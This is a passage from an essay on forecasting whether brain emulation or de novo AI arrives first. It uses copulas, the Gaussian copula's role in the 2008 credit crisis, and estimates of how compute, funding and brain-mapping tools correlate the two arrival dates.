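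Ruling out the extremes also takes an assumption, and some assumptions would already contain the answer. *Risk Aggregation under Dependence Uncertainty and an Order Constraint* (2021) gets different limits on the total of two financial losses by assuming that one loss is never larger than the other. For two arrival dates, the equivalent assumption would be that one route never arrives later than the other, which is what the forecaster is trying to find out. Choosing a family of copulas narrows the range without assuming the answer. Without an assumption about how the two dates are related, the midpoint of the example pair's range, 0.78, is no more likely to be right than 0.7 or 0.9.

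## Copulas: adding dependence to fixed arrival forecasts

The two forecasts for the example pair allow any probability from 0.56 to almost 1 that A comes first. Choosing a copula narrows that range to a single number, because a copula fully describes how the two dates depend on each other. It doesn't change either forecast curve.

### Sklar's theorem

A date's rank is the probability that the route has arrived by then, and it puts both routes on the same scale. If a forecast curve has no jumps and rises all the way to one, the rank of the route's arrival date is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, whether the forecast is early or late, narrow or wide.

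A copula is a joint distribution for two ranks. C(u, v) is the probability that A's rank is at most u and B's rank is at most v. If the routes are independent, C(u, v) = uv. If they always arrive at the same rank, C(u, v) is the smaller of u and v.

The mathematician Abe Sklar proved in 1959 that every joint distribution of two dates has the form

P(A by s and B by t) = C(F_A(s), F_B(t)),

where F_A and F_B are the two forecast curves. The converse also holds. Any copula, combined with any two curves, gives a joint distribution that has those curves as its marginals. Donnelly and Embrechts (2010), in *The Devil Is in the Tails*, call the converse the easy part of the theorem, but it is the part a forecaster needs. It means that nobody has to revise either forecast in order to add dependence.

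When both curves are continuous, only one copula fits a given joint distribution. Forecasts in whole years give curves with jumps, so more than one copula can fit.

### From a copula to an ordering probability

A copula supplies what the independence calculation lacks, the chance that B has not arrived by date t given that A arrives at t. Write C₁(u, v) for the partial derivative of C with respect to u, the rate at which C(u, v) rises as u increases and v stays fixed. This is the probability that B's rank is at most v when A's rank is exactly u. With both curves read at the same date,

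P(A before B) = ∫ f(t) × [1 − C₁(F_A(t), F_B(t))] dt,

where f is A's density. For independent routes C₁(u, v) = v, and the formula is the one used at the start.

The Gaussian copula takes its ranks from two normally distributed variables with correlation ρ. Its partial derivative is

C₁(u, v) = Φ([Φ⁻¹(v) − ρΦ⁻¹(u)] / √(1 − ρ²)),

where Φ⁻¹ turns a rank into a number of standard deviations from the centre. Suppose ρ is 0.5 and A arrives in 2045, which is 1.25 standard deviations late. B's overall chance of not having arrived by 2045 is 0.66, but given that A is so late, it is 0.89.

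Simulation is often easier than the integral, especially if a forecaster has drawn the curves by hand. Li (2000), in *On Default Correlation*, describes a procedure for companies that may default on their debts. For two routes to advanced AI, the steps are:

1. Draw two independent numbers, x and y, from a standard normal distribution.
2. Calculate w = ρx + √(1 − ρ²) × y, which has correlation ρ with x.
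3. Turn both into ranks: Φ(x) for A and Φ(w) for B.
4. Find the date with that rank on each route's forecast curve. If the curve levels off below the rank, the route never arrives in this draw.
5. Record which route came first. Repeat 100,000 times and divide A's wins by the number of draws.

For example, if x is 1 and y is −1, A arrives in 2043. With ρ = 0.5, w is −0.37 and B arrives in 2045, so A arrives first. With ρ = 0, the same draw gives w = −1, and B arrives first, in 2038. Over 100,000 draws, the sampling error in the share where A arrives first is about 0.001.

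### The example pair at five correlations

With a Gaussian copula, B's date minus A's is still normal with a mean of 15 years, but its variance becomes 64 + 144 − 192ρ.

| Correlation | Standard deviation of the gap (years) | A comes first | B comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 20.0 | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| −0.5 | 17.4 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| 0 | 14.4 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 10.6 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| 0.9 | 5.9 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

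Positive correlation raises the probability that A arrives first because it makes the 15-year lead more dependable. B usually arrives first only if A is late, and with positive correlation B tends to be late in the same worlds. The correlation slightly lowers A's chance of being first in worlds where A is early. If A arrives in 2025, a correlation of 0.5 lowers the chance that B has not yet arrived from 0.98 to 0.95. This decrease is much smaller than the increase in worlds where A arrives in the 2040s.

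Even at a correlation of −1, A's chance of arriving first is well above the floor of 0.56, because when B arrives first, its lead is often much longer than necessary. For example, if A arrives in 2051, B arrives in 2026, although a lead of one day would be enough. No Gaussian copula can produce the narrow leads for B that would lower A's chance to the floor.

### When correlation does not help the favourite

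If both medians were 2035, the gap between the arrival dates would follow a normal distribution centred on zero, so each route would have a 0.5 chance of arriving first at any correlation. The exception is two identical forecasts with a correlation of 1, which would always tie. The even split depends on the Gaussian copula linking early dates as closely as late ones. A Clayton copula links early dates more closely. With standard deviations still at 8 and 12 years and moderate dependence (θ = 1 in the formula below), it lowers A's chance of arriving first to 0.475.

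Two identical forecasts also give one half, apart from ties, if the copula is symmetric, meaning that swapping the two routes' ranks makes no difference, or C(u, v) = C(v, u). The Gaussian copula and the other common families are symmetric. De Santis and colleagues prove that if A's curve is at or above B's at every date, A's chance of arriving no later than B is at least what the same copula would give for identical forecasts, which is at least one half if the copula is symmetric.

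In the earlier case, where A's curve was always higher but by at most five percentage points, B could still have come first with probability 0.95. With a symmetric copula, B's chance is at most 0.5. But a forecaster who uses one assumes that each route depends on the other in the same way, which is doubtful for actual dates if A's success would speed up B but not the reverse.

In a third case, dependence can reverse which route is more likely to come first. If the routes always arrive at the same rank in their respective forecasts, the probability that A comes first is the share of ranks at which A's date is earlier. In the example pair, A is earlier at nearly all ranks. But some pairs of forecasts cross, so that one route is earlier at some ranks and later at others. Suppose route E is equally likely to arrive in 2030, 2032, 2045, 2047 or 2049, and route F in 2040, 2042, 2044, 2046 or 2048.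 If they are independent, E comes first in 13 of the 25 combinations, a probability of 0.52. If their ranks always agree, E comes first only when it arrives in 2030 or 2032, a probability of 0.40, and F arrives a year earlier at the other three ranks.

Forecasts for a route that will either succeed soon or run into serious trouble can have this shape. A forecaster should compare the two curves at the same percentiles, say the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th, before assuming that a shared driver favours the front-runner.

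### Choosing a family of copulas

Two copulas can have the same overall strength of dependence but concentrate it in different parts of the distribution. Comparing them fairly requires a measure that, unlike ordinary correlation, does not change with the shape of the forecasts. In the Gaussian copula, for example, ρ is the correlation between two hidden normal variables, and Li points out that the correlation between the default times in his model is much smaller than ρ.

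Kendall's tau depends only on ranks. For two possible worlds drawn at random, it is the probability that the world with the later date for A also has the later date for B, minus the probability that it has the earlier date for B. For a Gaussian copula with correlation ρ, tau is (2/π) × arcsin ρ, so a correlation of 0.5 gives a tau of one third.

Three other common families each have a single parameter θ:

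- Clayton: C(u, v) = (u^(−θ) + v^(−θ) − 1)^(−1/θ), with tau equal to θ/(θ + 2).
- Gumbel: C(u, v) = exp(−[(−ln u)^θ + (−ln v)^θ]^(1/θ)), with tau equal to 1 − 1/θ.
- Frank: C(u, v) = −(1/θ) × ln[1 − (1 − e^(−θu))(1 − e^(−θv))/(1 − e^(−θ))], with no simple formula for tau.

Applied to arrival dates, a Clayton copula makes it relatively likely that both routes arrive extremely early, while a Gumbel copula does the same for extremely late arrivals. Frank and Gaussian copulas are symmetric between these two extremes, but the Frank copula gives each extreme less probability than the Gaussian does.

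The coefficient of upper tail dependence measures this at the limit. It is the chance that B's rank exceeds q, given that A's does, as q approaches 1. Donnelly and Embrechts give it as 2 − 2^(1/θ) for a Gumbel copula, which is 0.41 when tau is one third. It is zero for a Gaussian copula with any correlation below 1, so under that copula sufficiently extreme delays to the two routes are almost unrelated.

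The difference appears well before the limit. Donnelly and Embrechts simulated 5,000 pairs from a Gaussian copula and 5,000 from a Gumbel copula, both with normal marginals and a tau of about 0.5. Both values were more than two standard deviations above average in 43 of the Gaussian pairs and 70 of the Gumbel pairs. At three standard deviations, the counts were 1 and 5.

The next table applies the families to the example pair. It includes a reversed Clayton copula, which swaps early and late. The columns for joint extremes use a tau of one third. Each chance in those columns would be 0.25% if the routes were independent.

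| Copula | Both in their earliest 5% | Both in their latest 5% | B first, tau = 1/3 | B first, tau = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 1.2% | 1.2% | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| Clayton | 2.6% | 0.5% | 6.5% | 0.5% |
| Gumbel | 0.9% | 2.2% | 8.1% | 2.1% |
| Frank | 0.7% | 0.7% | 8.1% | 2.4% |
| Reversed Clayton | 0.5% | 2.6% | 8.5% | 3.6% |

At the lower tau, the choice of copula family changes the probability that A comes first by only two percentage points. Moving from independence to any of these copulas changes it by six to eight points, so the strength of the dependence matters more than the family. At the higher tau, A is almost certain to come first under every family, but B's small chance is seven times as large with the reversed Clayton copula as with the ordinary one.

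This is because the two forecasts are closer together at the early end: their 5th percentiles are about 8 years apart and their 95th percentiles about 22. The Clayton copula links the dates most tightly at the early end, where B could most easily arrive first, while its reversed form links them most tightly at the late end, where A has a long lead anyway. At the higher tau, when B arrives first, A arrives before 2037 in over 90% of cases under the reversed copula and after 2045 in about 80% of cases under the ordinary Clayton copula.

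A forecaster who mainly fears a war or a collapse in chip production that would delay both routes has reason to use a Gumbel copula. A Clayton copula makes more sense for one who expects a single discovery to unlock both. The choice has little effect on which route is the favourite in the example pair, but it matters to someone deciding whether a 1% or a 4% chance is worth preparing for.

### Stress, strength and two dams

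Engineers calculate the same probability in stress-strength models, where a part's reliability is the probability that its strength exceeds the stress on it. Most of this work assumes that stress and strength are independent. Copulas let researchers drop that assumption, and *On the dependency in stress-strength models* (2025) uses them for exponential distributions with both positive and negative dependence.

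Domma and Giordano (2012) applied the method outside engineering in *A stress-strength model with dependent variables to measure household financial fragility*. They call a household fragile if it consumes more in a year than it earns. Using Bank of Italy survey data from 2008, they joined income and consumption with a Frank copula and found that assuming independence overstates the share of fragile households, because households with high consumption tend to have high incomes too. Similarly, assuming independence overstates B's chance of arriving first in the example pair if late dates for B tend to go with late dates for A.

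*Reliability estimation in dependent stress–strength model with Clayton copula* (Kızılaslan, 2026) shows how much dependence alone can change the result. In one simulation with both marginals fixed, raising the Clayton parameter from 0.5 to 10 (tau from 0.2 to 0.83) increased the probability that strength exceeds stress from 0.59 to 0.74.

He then applied the model to Istanbul's two largest dams, Terkos on the European side and Omerli on the Asian side. When Terkos is emptier than Omerli, the European side may need water from across the Bosphorus. From 95 monthly averages for the autumns since 2000, he estimated a probability of about 0.50 that Terkos is fuller. The correlation between the two levels was 0.49, but it hardly affects this probability, because the dams have similar distributions of water levels, and a symmetric copula with nearly identical marginals gives about one half however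 strong the dependence. His four estimation methods gave values of θ between 0.51 and 1.24, but all gave probabilities between 0.49 and 0.51.

Kızılaslan also tested Clayton, Gumbel and Frank copulas against the data, and all three fitted acceptably. He chose Clayton because both dams are often low at once. Even 95 paired observations did not rule out any of the three, so a forecaster with no paired observations of AI arrival dates has to choose a copula by judgement.

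Dependence also changes the forecast for whichever route comes first. In the example pair, the chance that neither route has arrived by 2040 is 21% if the routes are independent and 25% with a Gaussian copula at a correlation of 0.5. This is equivalent to the chance that a series system, which stops when any part fails, is still working. *Use of copula functions in error assessment* (Bhattacharjee, Nanda and Patra, 2025) measures the error from wrongly treating the parts of such a system as independent. Someone planning for the first arrival of advanced AI by either route therefore needs the copula too, even if they aren't interested in the order.

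### The precedent in credit markets

The best-known use of copulas was to join separate forecasts of when companies would default. Li, then at the risk-analysis firm RiskMetrics, used the market prices of each company's debt to derive a curve giving its probability of default by each date. He needed a joint distribution with those curves as its marginals, and wrote that "this problem has no unique solution". He chose a Gaussian copula and used the correlation between two companies' asset values as its parameter.

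One of his examples shows how much that parameter can affect a price. Five companies each default at a rate of 0.1 a year, and a contract pays one dollar if any of them defaults within two years. The contract is worth 58 cents if the companies are independent and 16 cents if they always default together, even though each company's default curve is the same in both cases.

The idea came from life insurance. In an interview published as *Copulas, credit portfolios, and the broken heart syndrome* (Puccetti and Scherer, 2018), Li said he had heard of copulas from a colleague who was studying pensions for married couples, whose deaths are not independent. A wife's death affects her husband's survival more than the reverse, a one-sided link that a symmetric copula cannot represent. Li said the choice of a Gaussian copula went back to an older model of company assets. His trading desk also tried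 other copulas at the same rank correlation.

Banks used the model to price collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which pool many loans and sell claims on them in slices. The safest slice loses money only if many borrowers default together, so its value is highly sensitive to the assumed dependence between defaults. By the end of 2004 the three main rating agencies were using the Gaussian copula. After the financial crisis of 2008, the journalist Felix Salmon called it the formula that killed Wall Street. Marginal Revolution's *The Gaussian copula and financial risk correlation* (2009) quotes the finance professor Darrell Duffie, from Salmon's article, as saying that the corporate CDO market relied almost entirely on this kind of model.

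Donnelly and Embrechts identify three faults in the Gaussian copula model. It has no tail dependence, although companies default in clusters during a crisis. Traders needed a different correlation to match the market price of each slice of a loan pool, when the whole pool should have had only one. And the model contains none of the economic causes of default, so a bank could not use it to estimate the effect of, say, a fall in house prices.

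Donnelly and Embrechts reply to the critics that banks misused mathematics that specialists already knew to be limited. Embrechts had pointed out the missing tail dependence in a talk in 1999, and *Risk 25*, a retrospective by the trade publication Risk, notes that the publication's readers were warned in October 2001. Banks could also have tested their prices with a Gumbel or Clayton copula, which Donnelly and Embrechts think would have put many of them off the supposedly safe slices.

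Interviews support the claim that users knew the Gaussian copula's weaknesses. *A device for being able to book P&L* (MacKenzie and Spears, 2014) reports interviews with five modellers before the crisis, four of whom were critical of the copula. One called it "an elaborate interpolation". They kept using it because accountants, risk controllers and other banks did, and because traders' bonuses depended on profits calculated with the standard model.

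MacKenzie and Spears also trace the worst damage to a correlation that the rating agency Standard & Poor's chose in 2001. The agency had little data on the correlation between securities backed by similar mortgages, so it assumed 0.3, the figure it already used for companies in the same industry. That was low enough for banks to turn mediocre mortgage securities into CDOs with very large top-rated slices. Citigroup alone lost $34 billion on such CDOs.

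The defence is convincing about the mathematics, since Sklar's theorem is true whatever number is put into a copula, but it is less reassuring about practice. People relied on the model despite knowing its faults, and testing other families at the same tau would not have corrected a tau that was far too low. A forecaster of AI routes is in much the same position as the agency was in 2001, with two respectable curves, almost no data on how they are related and a convenient number from another field. Asking experts for the correlation may be better than borrowing that number, but using a range of correlations is safer than relying on one.

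### Causes and interventions

A copula describes how two arrival dates vary together, but not why. A correlation of 0.5 between A and B could come from a shared supply of chips, investors who fund or abandon both routes at once, or tools that both sets of researchers use. All three could produce the same copula and the same ordering probability of 0.92, but the cause matters to anyone trying to change which route arrives first.

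Suppose a funder spends enough on route B to bring its median forward from 2050 to 2040. With the same standard deviations and a correlation of 0.5, B's chance of coming first rises from 8% to 32% if the money affects only B. If the money also pays for tools that bring A's median forward by five years, B's chance rises only to 17%. The money might also weaken the dependence between the routes, for instance by giving B its own supply of chips, and then a correlation of 0.5 would be too high.

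The same problem arises with a ban. If A arrives in 2051, two standard deviations late, the copula moves B's median from 2050 to 2062, because whatever delayed A has probably delayed B. But if A is late only because governments banned work on it until 2051, the delay is no reason to expect B in 2062. If the ban frees chips and researchers for B, B may well arrive before 2050.

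## Compute, funding and neuroscience tools: how strongly they tie the routes together

To estimate the correlation between the arrival dates of brain emulation and de novo AI, a forecaster needs to know what could move both dates. Compute, funding and research tools are the obvious candidates, but each contributes to the correlation only if it affects both dates. Suppose a driver accounts for a share *a* of the variance in one date and a share *b* of the variance in the other. If the drivers are independent of each other and their effects are linear, the driver adds √(*ab*) to the correlation, or subtracts that amount if it speeds up one route and slows down the other. For example, a driver that speeds up both routes and accounts for half of the variance in the AI date but only 2% of the variance in the emulation date adds 0.1.

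The dates in question are undisturbed ones, so any help that emulation might get from a finished AGI doesn't count.

### Compute

De novo AI depends heavily on compute. Developers have improved their models largely by training bigger ones on more chips. xAI, for example, started its Colossus cluster with 100,000 Nvidia H100 processors. Faster growth in compute would make de novo AI arrive sooner, and a lasting shortage would delay it. Algorithms and training data matter too, so a plausible guess is that compute accounts for a quarter to a half of the uncertainty in the arrival date.

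Emulation also needs a lot of compute, but engineers may already have enough. The table gives estimates from the web summary by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), *State of Brain Emulation 2025*. A petaflop is 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations per second, and an exaflop is a thousand times more.

| Brain | Neurons | Memory | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 70 million | 1–2 terabytes | 5–10 petaflops |
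| Human | 86 billion | 1–3 petabytes | about 10 exaflops |

In their full report, Zanichelli and colleagues put the theoretical speed of Colossus at over 100 exaflops, and the supercomputer El Capitan has more than 5 petabytes of fast memory. The same report also gives a much lower estimate of the speed needed to simulate a mouse brain, about 0.1 petaflops, so these estimates are loose. A small cluster could meet either mouse figure. Schons translates the requirements into about 20 graphics processors (GPUs) for a mouse brain and 20,000 for a human brain, while a fruit fly's brain fits on one GPU.

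A simulation by researchers at Fudan University in China shows that hardware alone does not reproduce the wiring of a human brain. They ran 86 billion model neurons, as many as a human brain has, on about 14,000 GPUs, at roughly a hundredth of real speed. They extrapolated the wiring from a scan of one author's brain, but the scan was far too coarse to show single cells. They gave each neuron about 600 connections on average, five to ten times too few.

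The worm *C. elegans* is even stronger evidence. It has only about 300 neurons, and according to Schons, a single chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple model neurons. Biologists published the worm's wiring in 1986, yet nobody has a full emulation of it. Researchers lack the data to set each neuron's parameters. The best recordings cover about half of the worm's neurons, for a few minutes at a time. A three-page overview, also called *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), concludes that the main barrier to better models is a lack of experimental data, not hardware or algorithms.

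Hardware still causes some difficulty because processors in a large simulation spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Over the past two decades, peak processor speed has grown about threefold every two years, memory bandwidth 1.6-fold and bandwidth between chips 1.4-fold. Over ten years, those rates multiply speed and bandwidth by roughly 240, 10 and 5 respectively, so emulation gains less than the growth in processor speed suggests. Software that updates a connection only when a signal arrives could cut the computing load by orders of magnitude, which would make compute matter even less.

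Compute also limits work with brain images. At a resolution of 10 nanometres, images of a whole human brain would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, compared with about 16 zettabytes of storage worldwide in 2025. Compression can already shrink such images 128-fold, to around 20 exabytes, but that is still a lot for one project.

The main reason to expect a stronger link is that nobody knows how much biological detail an emulation needs. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that emulating a human brain would take between 10¹⁵ and 10³⁰ operations per second. The estimates in the table are for fairly simple neurons that cannot form lasting memories. If the true figure were 10³⁰, Colossus would be about ten billion times too slow, and closing the gap would take about 42 years if compute tripled every two years. Slow growth in compute would then delay both routes.

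Someone who expects simple neuron models to be enough might attribute 5% of emulation's uncertainty to compute, which would add 0.11 to 0.16 to the correlation. Someone who expects emulation to require molecular detail might attribute 30%, which would add 0.27 to 0.39. The lower range seems more likely, because an emulation with molecular detail would also need molecular data from an entire brain, and researchers are even further from collecting that data than from having computers that could use it.

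### Money and people

Funding can push the two dates in the same direction or in opposite ones. Rising share prices and cheap credit make it easier to pay for data centres and for neuroscience, and a recession makes both harder. But the routes also compete for some of the same donors, engineers and chips.

The competitors have very unequal funding. Technology companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres, mostly for AI. The *State of Brain Emulation 2025* overview puts worldwide funding for basic neuroscience at roughly $0.5 billion a year over the past 20 years. It doesn't define "basic neuroscience", but the category must be narrow, since that sum is only about 1% of the US National Institutes of Health's budget. Flourish, the brain-inspired AI startup, has raised about $0.5 billion.

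Recent announcements do not change this much. The Stanford Digital Brain Project, launched in November 2026, has private donors, but none of its money is for emulation in the strict sense. The Transmitter reports that Stanford would not disclose how much the donors gave. The team plans to collect 14,000 hours of recordings over five years. At about $1,000 an hour, a commonly quoted cost of functional MRI, the scanner time would come to about $14 million, although some recordings will use magnetoencephalography instead.

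The same is true of a $19 million effort led by Davi Bock, whose laboratory took the 21 million images behind the first complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain. Bock wants to build a service that runs smaller electron-microscopy projects for biologists who have no access to the equipment, and does not intend to map another whole brain, according to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026).

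Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on emulation. In a field this small, a single donor could change the schedule. The overview puts the cost of emulating a brain with under a million neurons in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, a mouse brain at $1 billion or more and a human brain at $10 billion or more. Funding may therefore explain much of the uncertainty about when emulation arrives. But most of that uncertainty depends on decisions by a few philanthropists and agencies, and those decisions barely affect AI. If general financial conditions account for 5% to 10% of the uncertainty about each route, they add only 0.05 to 0.1 to the correlation.

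Competition for resources mainly affects emulation. Emulation projects could hire 500 more engineers without delaying AI, but AI companies can easily outbid neuroscience laboratories for people who write image-analysis software. In an AI boom, AI would arrive sooner and emulation might lose staff. In a slump, emulation projects could get engineers and second-hand chips more easily. Both effects lower the correlation between the two arrival dates.

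But an AI boom also helps neuroscience. Google contributed to the map of a male fruit fly's brain and central nervous system shown in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026). One of Stanford's main donors, Mark Stevens, is a venture capitalist. Worry about AI can also bring people into the field. Schons took up emulation mainly because he hoped it would reduce the risks of advanced AI, though he is now less sure it would. These effects probably cancel much of the rivalry, leaving a contribution between −0.1 and zero.

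### Tools for mapping brains

A connectome is a map of the connections between neurons. To make one, researchers slice brain tissue into very thin layers and photograph each layer with an electron microscope. Software then traces neurons from image to image, and people check for places where the software has split one neuron in two or joined two neurons together. This proofreading takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fruit-fly neuron and can take 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron.

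In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that a complete mouse connectome would take up to 17 years and cost $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for proofreading, according to Schons. Human labour therefore made up more than 95% of the total. Because of three new tools, Schons now thinks that about five years and $100 million could be enough, though elsewhere in the same essay he puts the cost of the first mouse connectome in the low hundreds of millions.

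PATHFINDER, an AI system from Google Research, learned the shapes of real neurons from thousands of human-checked examples. When the tracing software proposes joining two fragments, PATHFINDER scores how plausible the result is. Its developers found that it raised proofreading speed 84-fold on high-quality images, to about 67,200 cubic micrometres an hour. If those are hours of human work, proofreading a mouse brain of about 440 cubic millimetres would take 6.5 million hours. Outsourced proofreaders cost about $10 an hour, so the total would be $65 million. Without PATHFINDER, the same calculation gives $5.5 billion, not far below Wellcome's range. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that the improvement still has to carry over to other kinds of images.

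Expansion microscopy enlarges brain tissue so that an ordinary light microscope can show details that once required an electron microscope. Researchers soak a sample in a polymer that swells in water, stretching the tissue up to about 20 times in each direction. They can also stain particular proteins, which helps them work out what each connection does. Using one such method, LICONN, researchers traced neurons in mouse brain tissue about as accurately as with electron microscopy. LICONN images tissue roughly 6 to 12 times more slowly than the best electron microscopes, but those cost millions of dollars and LICONN needs only a standard light microscope.

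Protein barcodes make neurons easier to tell apart. Viruses carry genes into the brain, and these genes cause each neuron to produce its own combination of proteins, which researchers stain in different colours. If the software loses track of a neuron in a damaged slice, it can find the neuron again on the other side by matching the colours. The nonprofit E11 Bio is developing the method for whole mouse brains. The main difficulty is delivering the genes, because one of the better viruses, injected into the blood, reaches only 5% to 20% of brain cells.

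The cost per neuron of mapping a brain has fallen sharply, but it would have to fall much further for a whole mouse or human brain. The first worm connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron, and recent ones for small animals cost about $100. For a mouse, proofreading alone has cost around $1,000 per neuron. To map a whole brain for about $1 billion, the full cost would have to fall to $10 per neuron for a mouse and one cent for a human. Scanning a human brain within ten years would also take around 30,000 electron microscopes working in parallel.

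Cheaper microscopy and barcodes could bring emulation forward by many years but would do almost nothing for de novo AI. They widen the uncertainty about emulation's arrival date only, which weakens the correlation between the two dates. Tracing software, by contrast, improves with the same machine-learning methods that drive AI. Because proofreading made up so much of the cost, better methods might seem to tie the routes closely together.

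Schons doubts it. He expects AI to speed up some steps greatly, but the work has dozens of interdependent steps, and many are limited by how fast chemical and physical processes run. Preparing and expanding a sample takes four to five days however good the software is. One project took about five years and hundreds of attempts to record 70,000 neurons in a living zebrafish larva and scan the same animal's brain. If better learning methods account for a quarter of the uncertainty about when AI arrives and between 1% and 9% of the uncertainty about when emulation does, they add 0.05 to 0.15 to the correlation.

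A wiring map is also not enough by itself, because researchers need to know how each neuron behaves. Zanichelli and colleagues think that recording every neuron in a human brain may never be possible. Researchers would then have to infer each neuron's behaviour from its shape, connections and molecules, an approach Schons calls speculative. Whether it would work may be the largest uncertainty about emulation, and de novo AI has no comparable problem.

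Brain-inspired AI has more to gain from these tools. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault points out in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) that the wiring behind a fly's eye looks much like a convolutional neural network, a standard design for recognising images. A map of a less familiar circuit might suggest a design that engineers have not tried. Models that predict a neuron's behaviour from its structure and chips that process signals only when they arrive could be useful in the same way. The Allen Institute, a research nonprofit, suggests that emulation could lead to AI that learns more efficiently and uses less energy. Emulation is therefore probably more strongly correlated with brain-inspired AI than with de novo AI.

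### What the fruit-fly simulations add

Two events in 2026 made emulation look closer. In March, Eon Systems presented its simulated fly. A map of the male fly's brain and central nervous system followed in September, with over 166,000 neurons according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. Within days, people had connected the map to video games.

Much of the simulated fly's behaviour comes from outside the brain model, according to Eon. The company uses only a handful of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from a real fly's brain to its body, including two for steering and one for forward speed. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, turn those signals into leg movements. The simulated eyes feed into the brain model but have so little effect on behaviour that the company calls their activity "decorative". The simulation largely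 omits hunger, hormones and recent experience, which change how a real fly responds to the same taste or smell. Eon says its results do not prove that wiring alone can reproduce everything a fly does.

The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* describes an experiment that gives a further reason for caution. Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington connected a model of the worm's nervous system to a simulated fly body and trained the combination to walk. A worm has no legs, so the ability to walk came from the training, not from the worm's wiring. Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist at the Janelia research campus, said that a random network might do as well in Eon's fly, and that Eon had not published enough detail for anyone to check. Philip Shiu of Eon agreed that the model is not a full copy of a fly.

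The September map includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, which should make it easier to connect a brain model to a body realistically. The video-game demonstrations made little use of this. Mineault examined the demonstrations whose code he could find and concluded that most do not run all the way from sensation to movement. The creator of one, in which a fly plays the rhythm game Beat Saber, said the fly had learned one song and could not play others. Mineault also lists what the map leaves out, including the exact strength and delay of each connection.

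None of this justifies moving a forecast for human emulation much earlier. The demonstrations do support the view that compute is not what limits emulation, because the models ran easily but still lacked the data needed to behave like flies.

### Wars, recessions and a moratorium on AI

Some events would delay both routes. A war that stopped chip production would affect AI first, but it would also disrupt laboratories and research budgets. A deep recession would cut investment in AI and donations to neuroscience.

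Rare events of this kind can add more correlation than their probability suggests. The example pair has standard deviations of 8 and 12 years. If part of this spread comes from a one-in-ten chance of a disaster that would delay both routes by 15 years, the disaster contributes a covariance of 0.1 × 0.9 × 15², or about 20. Dividing by 8 × 12 gives a correlation of 0.21. A forecaster should leave this contribution out if both forecasts already exclude disasters.

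Some regulation would affect only one route. Stricter rules on experiments with animals or human brain tissue would delay emulation but not de novo AI. A moratorium on AI would delay de novo AI without delaying emulation, and might even speed emulation up. A one-in-ten chance of a moratorium that delayed AI by 15 years and brought emulation forward by five would contribute about −0.07 to the example pair's correlation.

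The effect of a moratorium would depend on its wording. A limit on the size of computing clusters would not stop work on flies or mice, but it could block a human emulation that needed 20,000 GPUs. A ban on advanced machine learning might also deprive neuroscientists of better tracing software. In either case the moratorium would delay both routes, and its contribution could become positive.

### The net correlation

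The contributions in the table are rough judgements, since there are no past arrivals to calculate from.

| Driver | Effect on de novo AI | Effect on emulation | Contribution to the correlation | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster growth in compute | Much earlier | Slightly earlier | +0.10 to +0.15 | Good for emulation's needs; a guess for AI's share |
| Better machine-learning methods | Much earlier | Somewhat earlier | +0.05 to +0.15 | Fair: measured gains in proofreading, but not in the whole process |
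| Good financial conditions | Earlier | Earlier | +0.05 to +0.10 | Weak |
| More competition from AI for money and staff | Slightly earlier | Later | −0.10 to 0 | Weak |
| Better microscopy and barcodes | Almost none | Much earlier | About 0 | Good for costs |
| War or deep recession | Later | Later | 0 to +0.20 | Reasoning only |
| Moratorium on AI alone | Later | Unchanged or earlier | −0.10 to 0 | Reasoning only |

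The midpoints of the contributions add up to a correlation of 0.3. The positive contributions cannot all be at the top of their ranges, because the factors behind them would then account for more than 100% of the uncertainty in the AI forecast. The correlation between emulation and de novo AI is probably positive but fairly low, and a range of 0.1 to 0.5 seems reasonable. If both forecasts exclude wars and recessions, the correlation is nearer 0.2.

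In the example pair, A has a 0.85 probability of arriving first if the routes are independent. With a Gaussian copula, this rises to 0.86, 0.89 and 0.92 at correlations of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. A forecaster who assumed independence would therefore slightly understate A's chance of arriving first, but would overstate B's by up to a factor of two.

The judgement about compute is the most likely to be wrong. If emulation needs far more biological detail than today's models contain, and researchers find a quick way to collect the data, compute would become the bottleneck and the correlation could reach 0.5 or more.

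## Structural models: deriving both dates from common causes

A forecaster can derive the correlation between two arrival dates from its causes instead of choosing a value directly. A structural model derives both dates from shared drivers, such as growth in compute, and from obstacles that affect only one route. The correlation estimate of 0.1 to 0.5 for emulation and de novo AI came from a shortcut that assumed each driver has a linear effect. Simulating the drivers removes that assumption and lets the forecaster change one driver to see how it affects the order.

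### Fixing the shared drivers

Two arrival dates are conditionally independent given a driver if someone who already knows the driver's value would learn nothing about one date from the other. In the chip-shortage example, A's date is informative about B's only because it reveals whether there is a shortage, so it adds nothing for someone who already knows whether there is one.

A forecaster can then use the simple independence calculation again, for one value of the driver at a time. The ordering probability is the average of the results, weighted by how likely each value is. Bairamov (2011), in *Copula representations and order statistics for conditionally independent random variables*, writes this as

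P(A before B) = ∫ P(A before B | Z = z) h(z) dz,

where Z is the driver and h is its density. With several drivers, simulation is easier: draw one set of drivers, draw each route's own obstacles separately, calculate both dates and record the order.

The same averaging produces a copula. Write C_A(u | w) for the chance that A's rank is at most u when the driver's rank is w, and C_B(v | w) for the equivalent chance for B. Once w is fixed, the routes are independent and the two chances multiply. Averaging over w gives

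C(u, v) = ∫₀¹ C_A(u | w) × C_B(v | w) dw.

Anyone who specifies the drivers has therefore also chosen a copula, even if they never write it down. They can still combine it, like any copula, with forecast curves from other sources.

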